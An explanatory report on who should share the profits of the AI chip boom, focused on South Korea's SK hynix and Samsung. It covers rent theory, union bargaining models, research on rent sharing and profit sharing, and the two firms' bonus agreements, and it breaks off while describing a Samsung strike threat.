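# Sharing the profits of the AI hardware boom: union bargaining, windfall taxes, public funds and citizen dividends

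## The AI hardware windfall and the claims on it

Artificial intelligence runs on specialised chips, and the few companies that make them have earned enormous profits from the demand for AI that took off in late 2022. Nvidia, an American firm, designs most of the processors that train and run large AI models, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them. SK hynix and Samsung Electronics, both South Korean, make most of the memory that supplies the processors with data. Who should share in the profits has become a political question, most of all in South Korea. *Should chip tax bonanza be shared with workers, society?* (Jung, 2026) describes a dispute there that was already well under way by June 2026. Unions wanted part of the profits for workers, the labour minister wanted some of the gains to reach suppliers' staff, the finance minister planned to put extra tax revenue into a public fund, and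 the president's policy chief wanted to pay it out to every citizen.

### Rent, quasi-rent and windfall

Much of the argument is about how much of a profit is "extra", and economists have more than one word for extra profit. A hypothetical memory plant costs 10 trillion won to build, runs for ten years and makes 100 million memory modules a year. Wages, power and materials come to 10,000 won a module. To recover the building cost with an ordinary return of 8 percent, an investor needs about 1.5 trillion won a year on top of those costs, which means a price of 25,000 won a module.

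| Price of a module | Revenue a year | Wages, power, materials | Surplus | Needed to repay the investor | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 won | 1.2 trillion | 1.0 trillion | 0.2 trillion | 1.5 trillion | −1.3 trillion |
| 25,000 won | 2.5 trillion | 1.0 trillion | 1.5 trillion | 1.5 trillion | 0 |
| 75,000 won | 7.5 trillion | 1.0 trillion | 6.5 trillion | 1.5 trillion | 5.0 trillion |

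Economic rent is income above what it takes to keep a worker, a machine or a firm in its present use. Once the plant is built, its owner will run it at any price above 10,000 won, because the construction money is already spent. The owner would therefore keep the plant running even without the 1.5 trillion won surplus it earns at 25,000 won. Economists call such income quasi-rent because it resembles rent once the plant exists, but nobody would have built the plant without it. If a government or a union took the surplus, nobody would build the next plant.

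Now AI companies start bidding for memory and the price rises to 75,000 won, while the plant, staff and output stay the same. After the investor has earned an ordinary return, 5 trillion won a year remains, which is rent in the full sense. It is also a windfall, meaning profit far above what anyone expected that comes mostly from outside events. Rent is measured against the return the investment needed and a windfall against what people expected, so the two amounts can differ. An owner who bet on AI memory years early might earn a great deal of rent but only a modest windfall.

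The top row of the table is the hardest to interpret, because memory prices swing widely and investors know this when they build a plant. If the price is 12,000 won for three of the ten years, the owner falls short by 3.9 trillion won in total, ignoring interest, and only a boom can make up the shortfall. If the boom lasts one year, 3.9 of its 5 trillion won is quasi-rent that arrives late, and 1.1 trillion is rent. If it lasts four years, about four-fifths of the 20 trillion is rent. Estimating how much of a memory maker's profit is available to share therefore requires an assumption about how long the boom will last.

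### Why the profits rose

AI processors can handle data faster than ordinary memory can supply it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) gets round this problem by stacking memory chips and placing the stack right beside the processor. Demand for AI data centres therefore creates demand for processors, for the leading-edge factory capacity to make them, and for HBM. Very few firms can supply any of these. SK hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron make practically all HBM, and TSMC has few rivals in making the most advanced processors.

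SK hynix's management expects the memory shortage to last until 2030, according to 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스, 분기 매출 첫 100조 돌파…영업익 83조원 '사상 최대'*. High prices would normally bring new suppliers or new plants, but management says plants take years to build and each generation of chips is harder to make than the last. The company's newest plant reaches full capacity only at the end of 2026, and the first plant at its next site, in Yongin, starts up in 2027.

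Demand for memory barely responds to price. A cloud company cannot use its processors without memory, and it worries more about falling behind its rivals than about an expensive component. Samsung's managers expect competition for AI leadership to push up spending on data centres again, according to Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026), and they think demand in 2027 will far exceed supply. Nam's *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (2026) reports that SK hynix has signed long-term agreements with 14 big cloud providers covering more than half its capacity for 2027 and 2028. These agreements are better evidence of demand than the forecasts, which come from sellers who have good reason to exaggerate the shortage.

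The shortage has spread beyond HBM because the same firms make ordinary server memory in the same limited factory space. SK hynix also credits its record quarter to server memory and to storage drives for data centres.

### How large the profits are

In the third quarter of 2026, SK hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won (about $63 billion) on revenue of 104.6 trillion, a margin of 80 percent (SK hynix, 2026). Operating profit is revenue minus running costs, including a yearly share of the cost of plant, before interest and tax. The operating margin was 72 percent at Samsung's chip division and 67 percent at NVIDIA. TSMC's net profit, which is profit after tax, was 51 percent of revenue, according to *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* (Nordqvist, 2026). For the year before, The Tech Outlook's *Samsung Electronics announces Q3 2025 results* gives the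 chip division's profit separately from the rest of Samsung's.

| Firm and measure | Latest quarter | A year earlier | Multiple | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung chip division, operating profit | 106.5 trillion won | 7.0 trillion won | 15.2 | Xinhua; The Tech Outlook |
| SK hynix, operating profit | 83.3 trillion won | about 11.4 trillion won | 7.3 | Nam |
| Nvidia, operating income | $77.5 billion | $36.0 billion | 2.2 | NVIDIA |
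| TSMC, net profit | NT$763.1 billion | NT$452.3 billion | 1.7 | Nordqvist |

The table understates the change because its year-earlier quarters were already part of the boom. Before the boom, in the third quarter of 2021, SK hynix made an operating profit of 4.2 trillion won (Gong, *SK Hynix Reports Q3 Operating Profit of 4.1718 Trillion KRW*). That was already more than three times its profit in the same quarter of 2020 (Lee, *SK Hynix Q3 Operating Profit Hits 1.3 Trillion Won*). The 2026 figure is twenty times the one for 2021. Samsung as a whole, including phones and televisions, earned 10.8 trillion won in the third quarter of 2022, the last before ChatGPT appeared (Han, *Samsung Electronics Posts Q3 Revenue of 76 Trillion KRW*), and ten times as much four years later.

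The Korean memory makers are the clearest case of a windfall among the four companies, though newer and more expensive products account for some of their gains too. SK hynix's revenue grew by about 80 trillion won in a year and its operating profit by about 72 trillion, so about 90 percent of the new revenue became profit. Samsung's chip division did nearly as well. Making and selling four times as many chips would have raised costs far more, so the extra revenue came mostly from higher prices. Nvidia, by contrast, doubled its revenue at roughly the same gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of making the goods), which went from 73.4 to 74.8 percent. TSMC's gross margin slipped from the previous quarter as shipments from its newest and most expensive process grew, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026).

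Profits are also very unevenly spread inside Samsung. Chips brought in a little over half the group's operating profit in the third quarter of 2025 and 99 percent a year later, while phones and home appliances lost money, according to 정 (2026), *'반도체의 힘' 삼성전자, 영업익 99% 책임…스마트폰·가전 적자 '극과 극'*. Phones need memory, so the rise in memory prices that enriched the chip division probably hurt the phone division.

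### Where a won of profit goes by itself

Without any added mechanism for sharing, workers receive ordinary pay, which companies deduct before calculating operating profit. That pay depends far more on what other employers offer than on the price of memory. Nvidia's operating expenses, which include the cost of its researchers and sales staff, rose 57 percent in a year when its operating income rose 115 percent. In South Korea, however, unions have won pay tied to profit, and Samsung's memory staff could receive up to 600 million won each for 2026, according to estimates Jung cites.

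The next claim is corporate tax, which applies at existing rates and needs no new law. The government expects around 125 trillion won from Samsung and SK hynix together in 2027. Samsung's operating profit was 107.4 trillion won and its net profit 75.1 trillion. Tax presumably explains most of the gap, but other items, such as gains and losses on investments, also fall between the two figures. Telecompaper's *SK Hynix posts record operating profit on AI demand* reports that SK hynix's net profit fell 58 percent from the second quarter to the third, while its operating profit rose 38 percent. Agreements to share profit therefore need to specify which measure they use. The Korean bonus agreements use operating profit, so the workers' share is calculated before tax and investment losses are deducted.

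Shareholders take a large part of what is left. According to EconoTimes' *Samsung’s Q3 Operating Profit Tops 100 Trillion Won on Chip Demand* (2026), Samsung declared a quarterly dividend of 30 trillion won, or two-fifths of the quarter's net profit. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion of its $65.3 billion net profit. SK hynix plans to return about 100 trillion won for 2026, at least 30 trillion in dividends and more than 60 trillion by buying and cancelling its own shares, which gives each remaining share a bigger claim on the firm. In October its board approved a further purchase of 20 trillion won of shares, but 박 reports that only half of these will be cancelled and the rest will go to staff as pay.

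Many of these shareholders live abroad. *AI trust crisis exposes cracks in Korea's stock market* (Choi, 2026) reports that overseas investors sold more than 220 trillion won of shares on the KOSPI, South Korea's main stock index, in 2026 up to late November, which gives some idea of how much they had held. A good part of every dividend therefore leaves the country, and Korean savers who own no shares receive none of it.

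The remainder goes to reinvestment. According to 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／毛利率稀釋 黃仁昭說明*, TSMC will spend $60 billion to $64 billion on plant and equipment in 2026. That is about two and a half times its third-quarter net profit. SK hynix expects its investment to rise sharply in 2027, and it held 98.7 trillion won in net cash at the end of September. Groups with a claim on the windfall are likely to target that cash, while managers who remember the last slump may want to keep it as protection against another.

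### Four ways to change the division

Unions can bargain for a profit-sharing bonus, which pays workers a share of the firm's profit set by formula. A windfall tax is an extra tax on profit above some normal level. A public fund saves and invests part of the state's receipts from the boom. A citizen dividend pays every citizen or resident the same amount of cash from a shared source of income.

Firms deduct bonuses before corporate tax, so each won paid to staff reduces the profit the state can tax. A public fund and a citizen dividend both need tax revenue, whether from existing taxes or new ones. In South Korea, both proposals rely on excess tax revenue, meaning receipts above forecast under existing rates. Money saved in the fund can't be handed out as a dividend, and by Jung's account the government was divided over which to prefer.

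The claimants also disagree about who earned the money. Yang Kyung-soo, who leads the Korean Confederation of Trade Unions, says that workers, including subcontracted workers, generate the profits and should bargain over them. Lee Jong-sun, of the state-run Korea Labor and Employment Education Institute, makes the case for suppliers' staff, because the big firms' gains depend on their labour. The Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' body, has told its members that the division of profit is not a subject for collective bargaining. Other critics note that oil refiners have had windfalls too, and that windfalls come to different industries at different times. This last objection has some force against a special rule for chips, but less against a general rule that would cover future windfalls in other industries.

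The invented plant raises four questions about each mechanism. Who gains, and who is left out? Who loses when the price drops to 12,000 won? Does the mechanism take only rent, or also the quasi-rent that pays for the next plant? What remains after ten years, when the boom is over?

### The fall in chip shares

These questions grew more pressing in the autumn of 2026. The KOSPI, where Samsung and SK hynix then made up more than half the market's value, closed at a record 9,114.55 on 22 June. (Some analysts count from a peak of 9,385 on 19 June.) On 15 October it fell 7.6 percent to 5,554.22 (Lee, 2026, *Black Thursday*). On 23 November it closed at 4,708.54, 48 percent below the record (Lee, 2026, *Seoul stocks lose 3.3% as AI rout tests gov't rescue plans*). It rose 6.3 percent the next day and lost most of that gain the following morning. At the close on 20 November, the KOSPI was down 46.6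 percent from its high, compared with 27.7 percent for Taiwan's main index and 18.1 percent for the Nasdaq.

Choi describes three waves of selling. In late June and July investors worried about interest rates and whether AI would be profitable, and in October they worried about the revenue growth of AI companies. The November wave came amid uncertainty over regulation, trouble in credit markets and turmoil in Nvidia's leadership. Much of this involves debt. Many firms borrow to buy AI chips, and the bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, were yielding more than 15 percent in October. Nvidia has invested in some of its customers and guaranteed some of their financing, so part of the demand for its chips depends on its own financial support.

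Profits did not fall with the shares. TSMC reported its record quarter on 15 October, the day of the Seoul crash. SK hynix and Samsung reported theirs two weeks later, and by 23 November their shares had lost another 14 and 15 percent. Profits are money already earned, while a share price is what investors will pay today for future profits. It drops when they expect those profits to be smaller or when higher interest rates reduce their present value. The crash is therefore a forecast that could be wrong, but it contradicts the memory makers' forecast of a shortage until 2030. Long-term contracts only partly settle the matter, because they hold prices within a range agreed with the customer, but a customer who can no longer borrow may not be able to honour them.

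Households are already poorer. Kim Jin-wook, an economist at Citi, estimated that Koreans could lose up to 563 trillion won on shares in the second half of 2026, about three times what Samsung and SK hynix together earned in the third quarter. Owning shares is the only way to benefit from the boom without a union or a law, but people who bought in June have done badly.

If profits follow share prices down, each mechanism has a different weakness. A bonus set as a percentage of operating profit shrinks automatically, which protects the firm but leaves the risk with workers, including any who took out a mortgage counting on the bonus. Workers whose bonus comes in shares also bear the risk of a falling share price. A windfall tax that takes part of the profits in good years and gives nothing back in bad ones can cut into quasi-rent. A public fund can save only what it receives before the boom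 ends, and if it simply bought the Korean index, almost half its money would be in the same two companies. A citizen dividend paid directly from chip taxes would dry up after a slump, when households that had come to rely on it were already losing money on their shares.

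## How workers win a share of a firm's profits

Workers can win part of a windfall without any new law, because a stoppage costs a firm most when it is earning most. Economists call this rent sharing, meaning that some of the firm's rent goes to its staff as pay above what they could earn elsewhere. The basic theory is a short formula, but it is harder to measure how much rent workers get, and the highest estimates are several times the lowest.

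### The bargaining formula

In the model, *a* is the outside wage, which a worker could earn at another employer, and *y* is the firm's revenue per worker after paying for power, materials and all other running costs except wages. The difference, *y* − *a*, is the surplus per worker. Any wage between *a* and *y* leaves both sides better off than they would be apart, and bargaining determines where in that range the wage falls.

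The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for bargains of this kind. In the version labour economists use, the two sides choose the wage *w* that makes (*w* − *a*)^φ × (*y* − *w*)^(1−φ) as large as possible. The first bracket is the worker's gain from an agreement and the second is the owner's. The exponent φ (phi), a number between 0 and 1, stands for the workers' bargaining power. Solving for the wage gives

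*w* = *a* + φ(*y* − *a*)

so workers get their outside wage plus a fraction φ of the surplus per worker, and the owner keeps the rest.

Suppose the invented memory plant employs 5,000 people who could each earn 80 million won a year elsewhere. Wages at that rate make up 0.4 trillion of the plant's 1 trillion won in running costs. When memory sells at 75,000 won a module, the yearly surplus of 6.5 trillion won is 1.3 billion won per worker. If φ is 0.1, each worker earns a tenth of that, 130 million won, on top of the 80 million, for a total of 210 million won.

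| Price of a module | Surplus per worker a year | Pay if φ is 0.1 | Owner's loss per strike day | Workers' loss per strike day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 won | 40 million won | 84 million won | 0.5 billion won | 1.1 billion won |
| 25,000 won | 300 million won | 110 million won | 4.1 billion won | 1.1 billion won |
| 75,000 won | 1,300 million won | 210 million won | 17.8 billion won | 1.1 billion won |

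The last two columns assume that strikers lose their ordinary wage and the owner loses the surplus. At 12,000 won, a strike costs the workers twice as much as the owner, so the owner can afford to wait. At 75,000 won, it costs the owner sixteen times as much as the workers.

Those losses are only right if lost output stays lost, which is the case at a plant running at full capacity. A half-idle plant can sell from stock during the strike and catch up with extra shifts afterwards. One more term, *d*, covers this. It is whatever the owner still earns per worker in spite of the stoppage:

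*w* = *a* + φ(*y* − *a* − *d*)

At 75,000 won, an owner who can make up half the lost surplus has a *d* of 650 million won, and the settlement drops from 210 million to 145 million won. At full capacity, *d* is zero. It is negative if the stoppage also ruins half-finished wafers or brings penalties for late delivery, and at minus 200 million won the settlement rises to 230 million. φ is 0.1 in all these cases. Automation raises *d*, which lowers the settlement, because a small crew of managers can keep part of an automated plant running. Strikers without savings or a strike fund have a fallback well below 80 million won and will settle for less.

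### How much rent workers get

Pay and profit tend to rise together, but that doesn't prove that workers capture rent. *Wages profits and rent sharing* (Blanchflower, Oswald and Sanfey, 1996) gives two other explanations. A fast-growing firm may have to pay more for a while to attract staff, even in a competitive market. Or the firm and its workers may be sharing risk, with higher pay in good years making up for lower pay in bad ones. Researchers therefore look for events that raise one firm's rent without affecting the rest of the labour market.

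Van Reenen (1996), in *The Creation and Capture of Rents*, studied whether workers share in the gains from their firms' inventions. He combined a count of major innovations by British companies between 1945 and 1983 with accounts and share prices. Innovating firms paid higher wages, and a rival's innovation tended to lower a firm's own wages, as one would expect if the rival had taken some of the rent. He estimated an elasticity of about 0.29, meaning that a 10 percent rise in quasi-rents raises wages by about 2.9 percent.

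However, company averages can overstate rent sharing, because a firm that does well may hire more skilled people, which raises average pay without anyone getting a raise. Later studies that followed individual workers from year to year found less rent sharing. Card, Cardoso and colleagues (2018) reviewed these studies in *Firms and Labor Market Inequality* and put the elasticity between 0.05 and 0.15.

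*Who Profits from Patents?* (Kline, Petkova and colleagues, 2019), the study with the most detail on who gains, used US tax records to follow firms that applied for their first patent. It compared firms whose applications were initially allowed with firms in the same technology and year whose applications were initially rejected. The two groups had been on similar paths before the decision, so later differences between them are good evidence of the patent's effect. Most patents are worth little, and only the most promising fifth made a clear difference. A patent in that fifth raised the firm's surplus, here meaning pay plus profit before interest, tax and depreciation, by about $12,400 per employee a year. Average pay rose by about $3,700, and workers got roughly 29 cents of each extra dollar of surplus.

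People already at the firm in the year of the application gained about $7,800 a year, or 61 cents of each dollar of surplus per worker (48 cents if inventors are left out). Most of the gain went to men and to the better-paid half of the staff, and the pay of new hires did not detectably change.

In Kline and colleagues' explanation, which doesn't involve unions, firms paid more to keep workers who would be expensive to replace. The median firm had 17 employees, and replacing an experienced one cost about as much as a new hire earns in a year. The groups whose pay rose most also became more likely to stay, which counts against the risk-sharing explanation, in which the extra pay only makes up for leaner years. In the formula's terms, an owner has a low *d* when bargaining with an engineer nobody else can replace and a high one when bargaining with a newcomer. A union can get the newcomer a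 share as well, because its members stop work together.

More recent work on Germany finds that workers get a smaller share and that different groups benefit. In *Patents, Firm Rents, and Worker Compensation*, Alam and Diegmann (2026) could not rely on the American comparison of successful and unsuccessful patent applicants, because the two groups of German firms had already been growing differently. They instead used the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others and that applicants are assigned to them more or less by chance. The elasticity was about 0.1, rising to 0.21 six years after the application. New hires gained too. In listed companies managers gained most, partly through bonuses, while in unlisted firms the gains also reached technicians, office staff and manual workers.

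Patents reward a firm for something it did, whereas much of the Korean memory profit comes from a price that rose for outside reasons. The nearest comparison is a study of energy costs by Mertens, Müller and Neuschäffer (2025). They found an elasticity of about 0.20 among German manufacturers, almost entirely because higher energy prices hurt pay. Workers gained nothing on average when energy prices fell. Workers' bargaining power can also weaken. *The end of rent sharing in the UK*, a post on the blog haskelecon (2026), summarises work by Brian Bell, Pawel Bukowski and Stephen Machin on British companies. They estimate that the pass-through to wages before 1999 was about 25 percent for value added and 7 percent for profit. Since then it has been below 10 percent and 1 percent, too small to distinguish from zero. Bassier and Budlender (2025) found in *When do employers share?* that South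 African firms paying the minimum wage kept their gains.

These estimates are hard to apply to a chip boom. If the price of memory rises from 25,000 to 75,000 won, the hypothetical plant's revenue after non-wage costs rises by 1 billion won per worker, or about $750,000. If workers got 29 percent of that, as in the American study, each would gain 290 million won. With an elasticity of 0.1, pay would rise by about 14 percent, or 15 million won for someone earning 110 million. Economists call both rent sharing, but the first gain is almost twenty times the second. The patents in the American study added $12,400 per worker, so I would not trust either method on a change sixty times as large.

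### Will owners still build the next plant?

The surplus in the bargaining formula includes the quasi-rent of 1.5 trillion won a year that repays the investor. A strong union can claim part of it once the plant is built, and investors who expect this build less. Economists call this the hold-up problem. *Investment and Wages in the Absence of Binding Contracts* (Grout, 1984) gives the classic analysis.

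If workers take 10 percent of the surplus, it has to reach 1.67 trillion won to leave the investor 1.5 trillion, which requires a price of about 26,700 won a module instead of 25,000. The price has to be 31,400 won if workers take 30 percent and 40,000 won if they take 50 percent. For the investor, these shares are equivalent to raising the cost of a 10 trillion won plant to 11.1, 14.3 or 20 trillion won. Grout proved more generally that, without binding contracts, the implicit cost of capital is higher than its purchase price and rises with union power, however profitable the firm is.

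He also showed that too much power can hurt the union itself. If investors expect a price of 35,000 won, they expect a surplus of 2.5 trillion won a year. When the union can take 30 percent of that, investors keep 1.75 trillion, which is enough for them to build the plant, and each worker gets 150 million won on top of the outside wage. When the union can take 50 percent, investors would keep only 1.25 trillion, so they don't build and the workers get no bonus. The union's members would then be better off if they could make a binding promise to take less.

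The evidence on unions and investment is mixed but gives the objection some support. In *Sunk Capital, Unions and the Hold-Up Problem*, Cardullo, Conti and Sulis (2015) compared manufacturing industries across OECD countries from 1980 to 2000 and found that union power reduced investment per worker. Theory predicts the largest effect where owners can't recover what they have spent, and a chip plant is a clear example. The Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, reviewed 147 studies and concluded that American unions often won higher pay at the cost of lower investment and slower job growth. It blamed American labour law, which gives a union a legal monopoly, so the conclusion may not apply to other countries.

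However, *Union Density, Productivity, and Wages* (2021) points out that unions can also make investment more profitable, since workers with a voice share information and stay longer, which raises the return on training them. IZA World of Labor (2023) adds that hold-up is a smaller problem when a firm can credibly threaten to move its capital abroad. A chipmaker can't move a finished plant, but it can choose where to build the next one, so a union that wants that plant nearby has a reason to limit its demands.

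In *Who Pays for Unions?*, Dodini, Stansbury and Willén (2026) estimated how union membership affects firms, using changes in Norway's tax treatment of union dues that altered the cost of membership for reasons unrelated to any particular firm. In the average private firm, more union members meant higher labour costs, fewer jobs and lower profits. In manufacturing, where firms face less competition, the average firm hired more people, produced more and maintained its profits, because it passed most of the cost on to customers. Memory makers also face little competition, but during a shortage they are presumably already charging about as much as customers will pay, so shareholders would probably bear more of the cost than in Norway.

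The effect also depends on what the workers' share is calculated from. The Korean agreements use operating profit, which already excludes a yearly portion of the plant's cost (1 trillion won in the example). A 10 percent share of operating profit raises the investor's required price to about 25,600 won, compared with 26,700 won for 10 percent of the whole surplus. If prices were steady, a share paid only after the investor had earned a normal return would not raise the required price.

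Memory prices rise and fall. After three years at a price of 12,000 won, only 1.1 trillion of a boom year's 5 trillion won excess is rent, because the rest makes up for earlier shortfalls. If workers take 30 percent of the excess, they get 1.5 trillion won, which is more than all the rent. An agreement can avoid this by letting the firm deduct earlier shortfalls first, though workers would then wait longer for a bonus.

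### A share of profit is different from a higher wage

Suppose the union at the invented plant wins a fixed wage of 210 million won during the boom, and the price then falls to 12,000 won. Wages cost 1.05 trillion won a year, but the plant has only 0.6 trillion left after paying for power and materials. The owner loses 0.45 trillion a year by staying open and will cut jobs or close. If the workers have a 10 percent share of the surplus instead, their pay drops to 84 million won and the plant keeps running at a small surplus.

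The American economist Martin Weitzman built a theory of employment on this difference in *The Share Economy* (1984). Imagine a firm with 100 workers, each bringing in 150 million won and earning 100 million. One more worker would add 90 million won in revenue, so at a fixed wage of 100 million the firm won't hire. If the firm instead pays its staff two-thirds of revenue, everyone still earns 100 million won. But the new worker now raises the total pay bill by only 60 million, so the firm gains 30 million by hiring. Weitzman argued that firms paying this way would nearly always want more workers and would have much less reason to lay people off in a recession.

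But each of the other 100 workers loses about 400,000 won a year when the newcomer arrives, so a union that has won a share has a reason to oppose hiring. Workers also take on the risk that revenue will fall, which they are usually less able to bear than shareholders are.

A bonus paid on top of a normal wage, as in Korea, encourages hiring less than Weitzman's scheme does, because the next worker still costs the firm the full wage. *The Effects of Mandatory Profit-Sharing on Workers and Firms* (Nimier-David, Sraer and Thesmar, 2023) shows that such a bonus leaves hiring unchanged if the firm's capital stock is fixed, because the firm deducts wages before calculating the profit to share. If a worker adds more than she costs, the firm keeps part of the gain and still has reason to hire her. But a new worker can dilute everyone else's bonus, so the conflict between insiders and newcomers remains.

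### Compulsory profit sharing in France

France has required larger firms to share profits since 1967, when Charles de Gaulle signed an order covering firms with more than 100 employees. The amount comes from a formula:

bonus pool = ½ × (wage bill ÷ value added) × (net profit − 5 percent of shareholders' equity)

Equity here means the book value of what the owners have put into the firm. Lawmakers thought 5 percent a fair return on it, so a firm whose net profit is below 5 percent of its equity pays its workers nothing under the formula. A firm with €100 million of equity and €12 million of net profit has €7 million of excess profit. If wages make up 52 percent of its value added, it pays its workers 26 percent of the excess, or €1.8 million. Firms usually divide this pool in proportion to wages, up to a cap for each person, and pay no corporate tax on the pool.

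In 1990 parliament lowered the threshold for mandatory profit-sharing to 50 employees. Nimier-David and colleagues used data from 1985 to 1997 to compare firms with 55 to 85 employees, which newly had to share profits, with two other groups. Firms with 35 to 45 employees mostly never had to share, and firms with 120 to 300 mostly already did.

At firms that began sharing profits because of the reform, workers' share of value added rose by 1.8 percentage points. Shareholders bore about 77 percent of the cost, and the state bore the rest by collecting less corporate tax. On average, wages did not fall to offset the bonus, and workers' total pay rose by about 3.5 percent. The gains went to blue-collar workers, clerks, supervisors and technicians. Managers and engineers also got the bonus, but their base pay fell by about as much, probably because the minimum wage and collective agreements protect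 the pay of lower-paid workers but not theirs. This is nearly the reverse of the result in the American patent study.

Sharing profits did not make workers more productive. On one measure the study rules out a gain of more than 0.25 percent, though workers might respond differently to a scheme their own employer had chosen. Investment fell slightly, but the fall was too small to distinguish from no change. The deduction for equity helps explain this, because by the study's calculation it kept the rise in the cost of using capital to about 2 percent, even though shareholders wanted a return closer to 13 percent than to the 5 percent deducted. This is the best evidence that a profit share need not cause hold-up, but it comes from firms with fewer than 100 employees, which had less capital at stake than a chipmaker does. Peru's compulsory scheme gives workers a share of a firm's whole after-tax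 profit, with no deduction for equity. A study of that scheme by Tolentino (2022), cited by Nimier-David and colleagues, found larger falls in investment and productivity, though other rules that apply at the same size threshold may account for some of this.

Firms tried to avoid the French law. Before the reform, there were 22 percent more firms than expected with 95 to 99 employees, just under the law's threshold, and this excess disappeared once the threshold moved. In Mexico, where firms must share 10 percent of profits, many avoided the rule by outsourcing their staff (Colonna and Aldeco, 2025, *Profit-Sharing, Wages, and Worker Compensation*). Large French multinationals shift 19 percent of their foreign profits to low-tax countries each year, and *Shift or Share?*, by Chiocchetti, François and colleagues, estimates that this cuts their employees' earnings by 2.6 percent. Profit-sharing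 agreements therefore give workers a reason to check the accounts, and French works councils hire accountants to do so.

The table applies the French formula to the invented plant, assuming that shareholders financed all of it and that corporate tax is 25 percent.

| Yearly pay per worker, million won | Price 12,000 won | Price 25,000 won | Price 75,000 won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage won in the boom | 210, if the plant stays open | 210 | 210 |
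| 10 percent of the surplus | 84 | 110 | 210 |
| 10 percent of operating profit | 80 | 90 | 190 |
| French formula | 80 | 80 | 101 |

At a price of 25,000 won, the French formula rightly pays workers nothing, because the plant earns no excess profit. At 75,000 won, it pays only 21 million won per worker. French lawmakers tied the bonus to labour's part in production, measured by wages as a share of value added. That share falls from 21 percent at the lower price to 6 percent at the higher one, and the workers' share of excess profit falls with it. When a price rise adds billions in value without any extra work, most of the money therefore stays with shareholders. Workers at a chipmaker can do much better by bargaining for a flat percentage of profit, provided that the firm still builds its next plant.

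## The Samsung and SK hynix profit-sharing agreements

SK hynix and Samsung Electronics have both promised their chip workers a fixed percentage of operating profit for ten years, with no cap on individual payouts. SK hynix's unions won this in September 2025, and Samsung's largest union used that deal as its model in May 2026. SK hynix pays 10% in any profitable year, half of it in cash. Samsung pays 10.5%, but only in boom years and entirely in shares.

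### SK hynix removes the cap

SK hynix had set aside 10 percent of its operating profit for a yearly bonus since 2021, Asia Business Daily reports. But it capped each person's payment at 1,000 percent of monthly base pay, or half a year's salary. In the 2025 talks, management first offered to raise the cap to 1,700 percent and put any money left in the pool into savings or pension schemes for staff.

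On 1 September 2025, SK hynix management agreed to drop the limit on bonuses. Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Labor and Management Reach Tentative Agreement on 6% Wage Increase* reports that the deal included a 6 percent raise and an annual bonus pool of 10 percent of operating profit. The company would pay 80 percent of each bonus at once and 10 percent in each of the following two years. The scheme would run for ten years, until 2034. A record 95.4 percent of union delegates voted for the agreement, according to Asia Business Daily's *Union Delegates Approve Agreement on the 4th, Signing Ceremony on the 5th*.

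At the time, analysts expected an operating profit of about 39 trillion won for 2025, which meant a pool of 3.9 trillion, or a little under 120 million won for each of some 33,000 employees. The forecast for 2026 is more than six times as large. Nam (2026), in *SK hynix labor, management reach tentative agreement for 2026 wages*, gives the figures:

250 trillion won of operating profit × 10 percent = 25 trillion won

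25 trillion won ÷ 35,000 employees = about 714 million won each

Press reports round this to 700 million won, or about $500,000. If only 33,000 people qualify, it is closer to 760 million.

Removing the limit mattered far more than the 10 percent, which was not new. If all 35,000 employees had earned 80 million won a year, the old rule would have capped each payout at 40 million won and the total at 1.4 trillion won, from a pool of 25 trillion.

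Deferring a fifth of each bonus also commits SK hynix to payments after the boom. Under the 2025 rules, a worker with a bonus of 700 million won receives 560 million at once and 70 million in each of the next two years. If profits collapsed, the company would still owe its staff about 2.5 trillion won in each of those years.

### From cash to shares

A year later, management wanted to pay up to 70 percent of the bonus in treasury shares, which are shares the company has bought back. The unions replied that this would make the value of their pay depend on the share price and break a promise management had made the previous year. SK hynix's shares fell from a peak of 2.919 million won at the close on 22 June to 1.5 million on 19 August. A worker who received 350 million won in shares at the peak would have had 180 million left by then.

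On 20 August, the negotiators agreed to pay bonuses 60 percent in shares and 40 percent in cash. A worker with a bonus of 700 million won would get 280 million in cash, 280 million in shares that could be sold the same year, and 140 million in shares spread over the following two years. The plan reduced the risk to workers by basing the number of shares on the lowest closing price on three reference dates and by letting staff ask for cash in the first year. The Investor's *Proposed plan puts 60% of profit-sharing awards in company stock* reports that the offer also included a 6.3 percent raise and a clause that let the company defer some wages if it made a loss.

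Members of the two production workers' unions voted the offer down. Some employees had already founded a fourth union on 13 August to oppose any payment in shares, and within a week it had more than 3,300 members. Management then offered to pay half the bonus in cash and half in shares, and to let staff take more of it in shares, up to the full amount, according to Financial News' *SK hynix Labor and Management Adjust Performance Bonus* (2026).

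*SK hynix unions agree to receive half of bonuses in cash* (Nam, 2026) reports that 57.08 percent of voters in the two production unions accepted the agreement on 16 September. More than 15,000 of the 16,000 eligible members voted. The technicians' and office workers' union had already approved the 60–40 split, but its members will probably get the production unions' better terms too.

By rejecting the August offer, the production workers got about 70 million won each in cash instead of shares, but the size of the bonus did not change. The company also kept its right to defer up to 3 percent of wages in a loss-making year, or 2.4 million won on a salary of 80 million. More than 40 percent still voted no, which Nam attributes to management rewriting a ten-year agreement after one year. Staff now know that management may ask to reopen the terms before 2034.

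### The strike threat at Samsung

Samsung's chip workers compared their bonuses with those at SK hynix, which the union said had been more than three times as large the year before. Their union, the Samsung Electronics Labor Union, formed in November 2025, according to JURIST's *Samsung Electronics reaches last-minute wage deal with labor union* (2026), and had more than 76,000 members at its peak, most of them in the chip division. It broke off talks in March 2026 and held a rally in April. Samsung's chairman, Lee Jae-yong, apologised publicly in May. After two rounds of state mediation failed, the union was ready to strike for 18 days from 21 May.

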